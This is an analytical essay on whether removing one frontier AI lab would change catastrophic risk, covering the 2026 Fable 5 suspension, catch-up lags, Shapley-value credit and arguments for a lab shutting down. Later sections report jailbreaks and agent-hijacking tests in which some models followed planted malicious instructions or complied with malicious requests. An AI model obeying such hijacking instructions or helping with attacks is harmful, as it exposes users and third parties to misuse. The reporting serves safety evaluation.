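The clearest recent case of a leading model being withdrawn began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that a government order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial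 AI product offline. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) notes that the president had set up a voluntary system for vetting new models ten days earlier.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the software flaws found using the jailbreak were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is right, rivals had already matched the skill that led to the order. But Anthropic was arguing for its model's return, and finding simple software flaws is a small part of what Fable 5 could do.

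By 27 June, the Commerce Department had cleared Anthropic to give its Mythos 5 model to trusted cyber defenders again (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), after most customers had gone without it for nineteen days.

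No rival matched Fable 5's capability during that time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, but it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with Fable 5's 60. In mid-July, Fable 5 still led, with Moonshot's new Kimi K3 three points behind. Neither Chinese model was a response to the order, because nobody could have planned and trained one so quickly. The public frontier dropped to the best models still on sale, then returned to its old level when the government relented.

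During the shutdown, customers could switch to an older Claude because Anthropic's other models stayed online. The venture capital firm Madrona argues in *Frontier No More?* that the shutdown also pushed buyers towards open-weight models, which no government order can switch off overnight, and led European politicians to call for national alternatives. The article quotes a software company's chief executive who thinks open-weight models could do 80–90% of what a frontier model can do in software development. Madrona doesn't say how many customers switched, and it invests in start-ups that would benefit if they did.

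The shutdown therefore suggests that rivals can replace a lab's product without taking its position. A business that needs routine programming may accept a model several months behind the frontier. If it switched to one, Anthropic would lose revenue, but no rival would reach the frontier as a result. Anthropic also seems to have kept its position, since Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the same index in November.

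### From an interruption to an absence

Nineteen days is too short to test what would happen if Anthropic closed. The company kept its researchers, computing contracts and models. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using those models, and the company told customers from the start that it was trying to restore access. Customers and investors had good reason to wait. Followers also had plenty left to learn from earlier releases. With a lag of six to eight months, they would not notice the loss of a leader's next model until long after it was due.

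Google's setback earlier in 2026 lasted longer. It dropped out of the top three during a gap of more than seven months between flagship models, but took first place in October. By November the top three were again Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so no outsider had kept the place that Google lost. Google came back quickly because it had never stopped developing models, and it had its own chips and the revenue to fund the work. A start-up that fell seven months behind might not find investors to fund its return.

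Anthropic's current delay is a better test of a deliberate slowdown, but it began only in November. If OpenAI or Google is clearly ahead by spring, that will be some evidence that a leader cannot slow down alone without losing first place. It would not show that newcomers can compete at the frontier, because both companies are already there. To show that, a company outside the three would have to use the delay to reach the frontier and then stay there after Anthropic resumed.

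A permanent closure would also free resources that an interruption does not. Anthropic's engineers would look for other jobs, its suppliers would resell the computing power it had reserved, and its customers would have to switch providers permanently. Rivals could then grow in ways that they could not in June, so the shutdown may understate how well they would fill the gap. But followers would also permanently lose one of the best sources they learn from, and nineteen days without Fable 5 barely tested how much they depend on it.

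## What the absence of one lab would change

Nobody has permanently closed a frontier lab to measure the effect, so every figure for the effect of a lab's absence is calculated, and depends on which other labs would be present. In the earlier example, labs A and B were at the frontier, C was a careful newcomer, and D, a less careful lab, was next in line.

### Three counts of the same lab

Measure risk in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe, and suppose the numbers are small enough to add. R_C is the risk from C's own work, for example if its model escapes control or thieves steal it, and R_D is the same for D. P is the risk that C adds by making A and B hurry. C's effect on the total is then:

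- Fixed slot: R_C − R_D
- Additive: R_C + P
- Open entry: R_C + p

Under *open entry*, D works at the frontier whether or not C exists, so R_D drops out. If many rivals are already close, the smaller p also replaces P. When one of three equal labs leaves a race, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from 33% to 50%. With thirteen equal labs, it rises from 7.7% to 8.3%.

The next table sets R_D at 6 points, P at 2 and p at 0.2, and tries three versions of C.

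| Lab C | Its own risk | Fixed slot | Additive | Open entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As risky as D | 6 | 0 | +8 | +6.2 |
| Careful | 2 | −4 | +4 | +2.2 |
| Almost harmless | 0.1 | −5.9 | +2.1 | +0.3 |

Two of these results are at or near zero. Under a fixed slot, C scores zero when it is exactly as dangerous as the lab it displaces. Under open entry, it scores near zero only if it is almost harmless and has many close rivals. Someone at a lab who says "if we left, nothing would change" could be describing either situation. In the fixed-slot case, the lab may be as dangerous as any in the industry, and its staff could still lower the world's risk 4 points by becoming careful.

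The two zeros would also change under different conditions. If a new law made D almost harmless, the fixed-slot score of the risky C would rise from 0 to 5.9, because C would now be keeping out a less harmful lab. The open-entry score of the harmless C would stay at 0 under that law, but it would rise to 2.1 if most of the other rivals gave up, because C's presence would then affect A and B again.

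With open entry, then, a lab gets no credit for displacing D and avoids most of the blame for competitive pressure, but the risk it creates itself still counts. Fast catch-up doesn't show that one lab changes little unless that risk is small or somebody else would have caused the same harm anyway.

In making the case for Anthropic, Amodei starts from a premise close to open entry and writes that where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". That is true of the risk each lab itself creates, but if lab D is at the frontier with or without lab C, C's good practices don't reduce the risk from D unless D copies them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused and others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By the same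 reasoning, one careful lab can achieve only a limited amount by staying.

Real cases probably fall between a fixed slot and an additive entrant. Let s be the chance that C's presence keeps D away from the frontier. C's expected effect on risk is then R_C + (1 − s)P − sR_D. For the careful lab in the table, this equals 4 − 8s, so the lab lowers risk if s is above one half and raises it if s is below one half. Anthropic's supporters and critics could agree on every other number and still disagree about s. The record of entrants gives only weak evidence about s. No outsider kept the place that Google lost in 2026, which suggests that places do not fill automatically, but Google kept trying to regain it.

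A commenter on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed a simpler test, that the company should race only if its models are safer than its competitors' by enough to outweigh the speed it adds to the industry. This test weighs a benefit like the fixed-slot one against a downside like the additive one. Under open entry, the benefit exists only if arriving before D prevents some of the harm D would do, and with a short lag D arrives soon afterwards.

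### How much later a capability would arrive

Some dangers come from a capability existing at all, no matter who builds it first. Any one lab affects only how soon these dangers arise.

Suppose lab A would reach some capability at month 0, lab B at month 1 and lab C at month 2. Without A, the capability arrives one month later, but removing B or C doesn't change when it first arrives. If the three labs take turns being first, the absence of any one of them delays a new capability by about ten days on average.

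That calculation holds B's release date fixed. This is reasonable when B is a month behind, because B must have nearly finished before A released anything, but less reasonable for a new research direction. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI, and it might have begun even later without OpenAI's example. Because A's absence could also delay B, one month is a minimum.

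The delay is much longer when one lab leads and all the others follow. In the starting case of the catch-up model from the discussion of the lag, the leader gains 2 points a month, and the follower is 8 points, or four months, behind and gains 1.2 points a month on its own. If the leader is removed and the follower can learn nothing more from it, the follower needs 8 / 1.2 = 6.7 months to reach the leader's last level instead of 4, and then advances at 1.2 points a month instead of 2.

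| Points above the leader's last model | Month reached with the leader | Month reached by the follower alone | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 6 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| 24 | 12 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| 48 | 24 | 46.7 | 22.7 |

Using the measured lag of four months to estimate the effect of losing the leader would give a figure that is off by a factor of more than three after a year of lost progress, and the error would keep growing.

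The assumption that the follower has nothing more to learn is too harsh for the first few months, since the leader's last model and papers would still be available to study. If the follower keeps closing a tenth of the remaining gap each month, it draws level in 5.1 months. That is a month and a half sooner than without this learning, and each later delay shrinks by the same amount. With the seven-month lag typical of open-weight models in 2026, and the same rate of progress from its own work, the follower would take 9 months to reach the leader's last level if it kept learning and nearly 12 if it did not.

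How fast a follower progresses by itself matters far more than this refinement, and nobody has measured it. A follower with a four-month lag might make 1.8 points a month by itself, or it might make 0.4 and learn the rest from the leader. If the leader disappeared, the first follower would reach the leader's last level in 4.4 months and the second in 20. Until then, both would look the same on a chart of benchmark scores.

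A closure could also speed up the follower. If the follower hired the leader's engineers and took over its chips, its progress might rise from 1.2 points a month to 1.6. It would then reach the leader's old level in 5 months, and the delay after a year of lost progress would be 8 months instead of 14.7. How much the industry loses therefore depends partly on what the leader's staff do next.

### When each lab is redundant but all of them are not

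Late 2026 looks more like the case with three leaders than the case with one, so the effect of removing any single lab looks small. If any of the three would bring a certain capability now, and the followers alone would take 24 months longer, then removing one or two of the leaders would change nothing, but removing all three would delay the capability by 24 months. Each leader is *individually redundant*, meaning that its absence alone would change the outcome little because others would bring it about, though the absence of all of them would change it a lot.

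The separate effects add up to zero and the joint effect is 24 months, so counting labs one at a time loses the whole of it. *Shapley values*, from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation, divide a joint result so that the parts always add up to the total. For the three labs the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the six orders in which the labs could have appeared.
2. In each order, note what each lab adds when it arrives. The first brings the capability forward by 24 months, and the other two add nothing.
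3. Average over the orders. Each lab is first in two of the six, so its share is (2 × 24) / 6 = 8 months.

The shares are equal because the labs are interchangeable. If A would arrive at month 0, B at month 1 and C at month 2, with the followers still at month 24, the same procedure gives slightly unequal shares.

| Lab | Delay if it alone is absent | Shapley share of the 24 months |
|---|---|---|
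| A | 1 month | 8.8 months |
| B | none | 7.8 months |
| C | none | 7.3 months |

The essay *Shapley values* (2019) defends this method with similar cases. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would still have had it if one of them had not, and the method gives each half the credit. The essay also imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and make it freely available. The harm is done once the first copy is out, so each of the ten can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The method assigns each a tenth of the harm.

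#### Harm that people do only together

Philosophers have discussed this problem in other settings. *Impure non-identity problem* (Tomlin, 2022) uses the example of Julius Caesar's murder. If several men stab a victim at once, he would have died even if any one of them had held back. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) explains that Parfit identified the responsible set as the smallest one whose absence would have spared the victim. For a capability that any of three labs would bring now, that set is the three labs and does not include a follower two years behind.

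Frank Jackson disputed this, holding that people who judge acts by their consequences make no mistake when they look only at the effects of each particular act. Ben Eggleston sided with Parfit against that view but thought Parfit was then committed to the odd claim that merely taking part can matter morally. Petersson avoids that claim by arguing that an act can help to produce a harm without making the difference to whether it happens. Each gunman is responsible because his own bullet would have killed, not because he belonged to a group. On this view, a lab that could have built the dangerous system by itself bears some responsibility, while a company that merely works in the same industry does not.

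Parfit (1988) later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that the mistake had been his own. The gunmen together act wrongly, because together they could have spared the victim. If neither makes a difference, then neither acts wrongly in what Parfit called the objective sense, which depends on the facts. Each may still act wrongly given what that gunman had reason to believe, and this is the sense that should guide decisions. Nobody needs to appeal to what a group does to decide what one person should do.

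### Which count should guide a decision

The 1988 draft also explains when to act alone. Parfit pictured outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. In a *flat valley*, one person's step changes nothing, but enough steps together lead uphill. Each person should therefore take the step if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, because a step taken alone does no harm. On a *lower peak*, a better summit exists, but anyone who sets off alone goes downhill, so each person has to judge what the others will do.

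A frontier lab that thinks about stopping is on a lower peak if its departure hands the lead to someone less careful or ends useful safety research. Suppose that all three labs stopping would gain 24 months, and that stopping alone would do as much harm as losing c months. If q is the chance that the other two also stop, stopping is worth it when:

q > c / (24 + c)

A 4% chance is enough if c is 1 month, but the lab needs a 20% chance if c is 6 months and a 50% chance if c is 24 months. Two people who agree that their lab is individually redundant can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much would be lost by leaving or about what the others would do.

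Karnofsky thinks q is close to zero. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, he considered the idea that people should choose as if everyone with similar reasoning would choose the same way. He replied that whether he leaves the race has little or no correlation with what most other players do, because they don't share his worries. He said rivals would welcome Anthropic's departure and find it easier to recruit. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, and his wife is a co-founder and its president.

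There are more signs of shared worry now than at the time of the interview. A year later, more than 1,200 lab employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the "need" to slow down. But Axios also described a consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A shared wish to slow down raises the chance of an agreement more than the chance that rivals would follow a lab that stopped on its own.

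#### Shares of credit as a guide to action

The essay *Shapley values* goes further and recommends choosing the option with the largest Shapley share for the money spent. In its example, twenty people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or each do something alone that is worth 10. The project would fail without any one of them, so if each person counts the difference they make by joining, each counts the full 100, and all twenty join and produce 100 in total. If they count Shapley shares instead, the project is worth only 5 to each of them, so they work alone and produce 200.

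The example works because everyone switches at once. If nineteen people have already joined and will stay, a twentieth who decides by shares leaves the project, and leaving destroys 100 to gain 10. This is Parfit's lower peak again. Critics add that shares can reward useless work. Someone who wanted credit for saving a life might push the paramedics aside and do the job worse, because the person would get credit for the imagined orders of arrival in which the paramedics weren't there yet.

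Parfit also rejected dividing a total into shares. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates his point with two people who together save two lives, when neither could have saved anyone alone. Each should count two lives, because both depend on that person's choice. By the same reasoning, each lab should count zero unless its choice affects the others, because no single lab's choice changes the date.

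Parfit's later view is the better guide for a single lab. A lab that quits should not expect to gain the world the 8 months that the Shapley division assigns to it. The Shapley share is more useful for dividing blame or the costs of putting things right. A government or a group of labs negotiating an agreement can change what all three labs do, so the relevant number for them is the joint effect of 24 months. Each lab's redundancy is not a reason to reject a rule that binds all of them.

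Anthropic's policy shows what happens when a lab bases its decisions on the difference it alone would make. The company used to promise to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of the policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

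That commitment applies when Anthropic is not redundant. If three labs are a month apart and all adopt the same rule, none of them has to stop. Anthropic partly covers this case by also committing to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones, and it says it might pause in other circumstances too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed a training run in November without waiting for its rivals.

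An extra lab can also make it harder for labs to agree to stop, even if removing it would not change when AI capabilities arrive. Some of Anthropic's critics point out that two labs would have to drop out to end the current three-lab race, but without Anthropic, only one would. If each lab independently had a 50% chance of agreeing to stop, two labs would both agree 25% of the time, and three labs would all agree 12.5%. A counterargument is that without Anthropic, the remaining companies would probably be larger because they would have taken on its staff and customers, and larger companies may be harder to stop.

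### Would others fill the gap?

The 24-month figure in these examples is invented, and people who have considered the real one disagree widely. One commenter in an online debate thought that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, very powerful AI would plausibly be delayed by five to ten years. He saw no strong evidence that anyone else pursued it as effectively, since he thought Chinese labs largely followed the three and other companies were copying them or pursuing dead ends. He said many researchers had toyed with reasoning training but put serious resources into it only after OpenAI released o1. Another commenter added that breakthroughs often come from a few people working in a direction that is unpopular at the time, citing Alec Radford's early work on GPT.

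The catch-up model can turn such predictions into claims about the followers. Suppose all the leaders vanish, the followers are seven months behind with nothing more to learn, and the leaders would have reached the capability in question in two years.

| Followers' own progress, as a share of the leaders' pace | Delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 months |
| 60% | 28 months |
| 37% | 5 years |
| 22% | 10 years |

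A delay of five to ten years would therefore require followers to move at between a fifth and two fifths of the leaders' speed. That seems too slow for 2026. Six labs were within ten points of the top of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and DeepSeek got its reasoning method to work on a model that predated o1. The followers would also gain from one another and could hire people from the closed labs. However, AI now does much of the work of AI research at the leading labs, and followers would not have the best of those AI systems. A delay of one to three years looks more plausible than ten, but this estimate assumes a rate of progress for followers working on their own that no one has observed.

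In an older exchange, one commenter doubted that anyone outside the three labs was a serious contender. Someone replied that Meta and Inflection AI were, and that staff from closed labs would start new companies. Inflection has since given up and Meta has rarely come close to the frontier, which supports the sceptic's view of those two companies. But their records are little evidence of how new companies would do if run by people who had built the frontier models themselves, which is how Anthropic began.

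Karnofsky expects "a slight slowing down" if everyone who thinks about AI risk roughly as he does stayed away from AI companies. Others would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow mainly because fewer skilled people would be working on it. He would welcome the slower pace but thinks the result would be worse overall. His estimate conflicts less than it seems to with the commenter's forecast of five to ten years, because he imagines every lab running without the worried people, while the commenter imagines the three labs gone. The first change could cause a short delay and the second a long one.

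Anthropic's account of what would happen if it alone paused is closer to the calculation with three leaders. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes a post in which the company wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Lawfare's analysts agree that such a pause would accomplish little. Both assume that the other labs would not change their behaviour in response, which advocates of a shutdown dispute.

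### The case for shutting down

On 15 June 2026, three days after the US government order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, argued that any one of the leading companies should close and say publicly that it does not know how to make the technology safe. His argument does not depend on the missing lab's work slowing the field:

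1. Companies say that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the same thing.
2. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that gave up its business over the risk of human extinction would send governments a signal they could hardly ignore.
3. At least three companies have said that they might prefer to slow down if others did. One that actually stopped would show them that coordination might be possible.
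4. A shutdown would probably not produce an agreement or good laws by itself, but racing ahead with some safety research on the side is even less likely to work.

In terms of the formula above, Dickens claims that quitting raises q. He also thinks c is small, because he expects the labs' safety research to do little to prevent AI from taking control. If that research is valuable, he suggests that a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. It could study existing models and make deals with other labs for access to newer ones.

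The post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* calls the usual objection to a pause, that a less cautious lab would overtake Anthropic, "fundamentally wrong" because it leaves out a pause's other effects, including those on governments. As evidence that governments can start paying attention, it cites Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's information security agency, who called for a German AI safety institute in response to Anthropic's Mythos. Her response shows that officials react to what AI companies do. But she was reacting to a powerful new model, so the example supports staying at the frontier as a way to get governments' attention at least as well as it supports pausing.

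Readers who replied to *A frontier AI company should shut down* mostly disputed step 2 or predicted who would gain. Some expected the public to conclude that the company had lost the race and was making excuses. One imagined a less scrupulous rival advertising to investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and claiming to have a new way to make it safe. Another thought that enough people dismiss the danger to start "a dozen more" frontier companies if a gap opened in the market. A dozen is unlikely because staying at the frontier costs so much, but one or two well-funded attempts are plausible.

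A further objection is that a lab's assets would still exist if it closed. One respondent expected the US government to demand the lab's model weights, chips and research for national security, and pass them to a government programme or a better-connected company. Another put the odds of this at about even, and doubted that the government could assemble a team as good as a leading lab's. Even without government action, if Anthropic closed, the computing power it has reserved would probably go to its rivals.

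The person who expected a government seizure still saw some value in a shutdown, because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be improving AI's capabilities. Karnofsky expects the same effect if Anthropic dropped out. But this effect depends on the researchers refusing to do that work elsewhere, and people who left because their employer closed, rather than out of conviction, would have little reason to refuse.

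Precedent doesn't help either side much. Participants found no example of a tobacco company that closed once everyone knew that smoking kills. Their nearest case was Patagonia, a clothing company that stayed in business after its owners gave 98% of its shares, all non-voting, to a non-profit in 2022. Dickens sees a minimal chance that any AI company will take his advice, but thinks somebody should say what ought to happen. One reader concluded that labs should secure the right to shut down before selling shares to the public.

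Several replies proposed that a lab stop developing larger, more capable models but keep selling the ones it has. Anthropic, for instance, could have stopped at Mythos 5 and worked on making it more reliable and harder to misuse. A lab that stopped alone would lose less this way than by closing, since it would keep its revenue, its researchers and a strong model to study, but it would also send a weaker signal. The revenue would not last. If the present lag holds, open-weight models would match the lab's best product within about six to eight months, and its closest rivals would pass it sooner.

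## Which effects of a lab rivals cannot copy

Rivals that match a lab's models within months can serve its customers and repeat much of its research. But they may ignore its safety rules, and they cannot undo an accident it has already had. Fast catch-up therefore reduces some of a lab's effects much more than others, and the effects it reduces most include benefits that people claim for a safety-focused lab.

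### Pressure on other labs

Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) argued that a careful lab need not speed up the race much, since it could avoid releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already had and, he thought, still make large profits. A commenter replied that almost nobody else was near OpenAI and Anthropic, so without competition from Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT and then with a plainer GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI had to respond to features such as Claude's ability to read 100,000 tokens at once. The commenter guessed that over nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and brought powerful AI three to five months closer.

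Karnofsky agreed that the effect existed but thought it was small, because labs in a crowded field face pressure whatever any one of them does. He also distinguished between releasing a product earlier and making progress earlier. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working towards GPT-4, and policymakers would have started paying attention later. The commenter expected the effects to compound, since an early success attracts money and talent that speed up later progress.

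The "many players" had not yet arrived in September 2023, when OpenAI still had a clear lead with GPT-4. But that lead also weakens the commenter's case, because OpenAI had less to fear from a weaker rival. Much of the estimate of three to five months rested on ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Anthropic had not yet put Claude on general sale, so OpenAI can only have been reacting to what it expected Anthropic to do.

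By 2026 the two companies were much closer. In early February they launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reported. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). If each company released a model every 51 days and ignored the other, two launches would fall on the same day about once in seven years, or somewhat more often because companies prefer working days. About one release in seven would follow the rival's within a week. So the February timing was probably not a coincidence, but the April timing could easily have been. Even a company that times a launch deliberately may move a finished model's release by only a few days, and neither case shows that OpenAI tested less or did its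 research faster because of Anthropic.

A follower that releases a cheaper model six to eight months after the leaders threatens their revenue from routine work, but gives them little reason to rush out their next model. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

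The pressure to release quickly comes mostly from labs within weeks of each other. Fast catch-up makes one lab's share of that pressure small only if many followers get that close. With three labs at the top, Anthropic's share is probably still substantial, though nobody has measured how much testing the other two skip because of it.

### Safety frameworks and laws

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments, such as a requirement to introduce stricter safeguards if a model could help someone make biological weapons. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later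 began to require such documents. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Anthropic counts this as a success for its race to the top. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have written similar policies anyway. The publication dates help a little in telling these explanations apart. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, five months before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to write one. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, and the other nine came after it. Anthropic's example may well have influenced OpenAI, but for most of the others the Seoul promise is at least as good an explanation.

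METR developed the idea in 2023 with Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, so it did not come from a frontier lab alone. Outsiders can also spread a standard once it exists. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described how animal-welfare campaigners got one food company after another to promise cage-free eggs. He thinks this worked because the change was cheap for the companies.

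Someone has to show that a safety practice does little to slow developers down, and a lab near the frontier is better placed to do so. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier to require what developers already do. A lab in second or third place could show that a practice is compatible with competing at the top, but a lab two years behind could not.

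The commenter in the 2023 exchange expected a careful lab to do harm in politics, because a company that needs investors will resist any rule that slows it down substantially. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since a rule that binds every company need not hurt any one of them. Amodei recently proposed a law that would slow Anthropic too. Supporting a law in an essay is easier than obeying one, but his proposals are some evidence for Karnofsky's view.

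The safety commitments that have spread among labs so far are often weak. All twelve frameworks describe protections for released models, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found many of the commitments vague. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median.

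A lab's influence can also weaken standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

Dubach suggests testing the race to the top by comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread. Z.ai's record allows a rough version of that test. The company took about six months to match GPT-5.2's general capability. In May 2024, under its former name, Zhipu AI, it made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the companies without one in late 2025, along with MiniMax and Mistral. More than two years after the promise, it released GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, without a framework, according to The Next Web's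 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Fast catch-up therefore reduces a lab's influence on standards. Its example may influence its closest rivals as much as before, but developers that have not followed that example soon release equally capable models.

### Spending a lead on safety

The most ambitious part of Karnofsky's playbook concerns a careful lab that gets several months ahead of its rivals. He imagines that its AI systems are by then roughly as capable as human researchers. The lab could use them to do huge amounts of safety research, or to build demonstrations of danger strong enough to convince people outside the lab. The labs behind it could then use whatever it published.

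A lab has time for this work only while it leads the nearest rival that would not take the same care. That lead is six to eight months over an open-weight developer, but may be only a few weeks over another frontier lab. AI researchers can fit more work into each week, but some experiments cannot go faster.

Anthropic's research on biological weapons risk shows how long it can take to assess a danger. In May 2025 the company decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low, so it switched on stricter safeguards. More than nine months later, despite work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A lead of six to eight months would have run out before the company had a clear answer about this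 one danger.

The lab would also have to know when to stop competing and start using up its lead. Another reader raised this problem with Karnofsky, who agreed it was a concern and hoped that safety standards written in advance would help. Anthropic's experience since then is discouraging, because it found its own preset thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected.

A short lead can still give other people time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in cyber capabilities as a chance for those with access to the best closed models to act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Suppose there are 100 serious software flaws, and defenders with such a model can repair 20 a month. They would repair 80 before attackers could find them with an open-weight model if the lag were four months, and 40 if it were two. The repairs last after the lead is gone, so a shorter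 lag reduces this benefit but doesn't remove it.

The more strongly Anthropic's supporters argue that it hardly speeds up the race because rivals are close behind, the less they can argue that it has months to spend on safety while those rivals catch up. If it does have those months, it is probably also pushing the frontier forward. Supporters can still make a modest version of both claims.

### Whether safeguards spread

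Some safety methods do spread. To meet its framework's requirements, Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' questions and Claude's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says this required many departments to cooperate and would not have reached the same standard without something like the framework. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. A follower has an easier task, much as DeepSeek did after o1, because it already knows the method works in a commercial product.

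Tests of Chinese open-weight models are less encouraging. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results.

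| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 31 public methods of hijacking an agent | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that software keeps improving | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involve building a working attack on software | Refused none |
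| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones |

The Next Web reports a similar comparison by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

One explanation is that followers copy the safeguards their customers want. A company that lets an AI agent read its email is harmed directly if somebody hijacks the agent, but a model that refuses a question about a dangerous virus mainly protects strangers. GLM-5.2's refusal of openly malicious cyber requests fits this explanation less well, and one model can't establish a pattern.

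Even a follower that copied every method could not give an open-weight model the same protection. Classifiers on the developer's servers cannot block misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights, and that person can also train the model to stop refusing. CAISI tested only what users could get by prompting, so its results understate how easy misuse is. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai got around the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. But the developer of a closed model can repair it after release, while nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

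Z.ai has tried a weaker version of the leading labs' restrictions on dangerous models. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic keep requiring organisations to register before using their models most capable of cyberattacks. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54% at building attacks on software, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Two weeks is a short time for defenders to prepare for a change that large.

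Fast catch-up lowers the value of safeguards that only one lab uses, because people that lab refuses can soon turn to another model. But if ten developers reach a dangerous level of capability instead of three, a method cheap enough for all of them to adopt becomes more valuable, because it reduces misuse of all ten models. This is a reason for a safety-focused lab to develop and publish cheap methods, even if a more expensive method would protect its own models better.

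### Misuse and accidents

Criminals can switch to a follower's model once it is good enough, which limits how long any one lab matters to them. Suppose a lab spends a year selling a model that is very useful to hackers, and an unguarded open-weight model matches it after seven months. For the last five months, the hackers could do the same damage without the lab. If the lab guards its model well, its safeguards hold those hackers back for the same seven months. A short lag therefore reduces a careless lab's blame and a careful lab's credit equally. Attackers have already begun to use the alternatives. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

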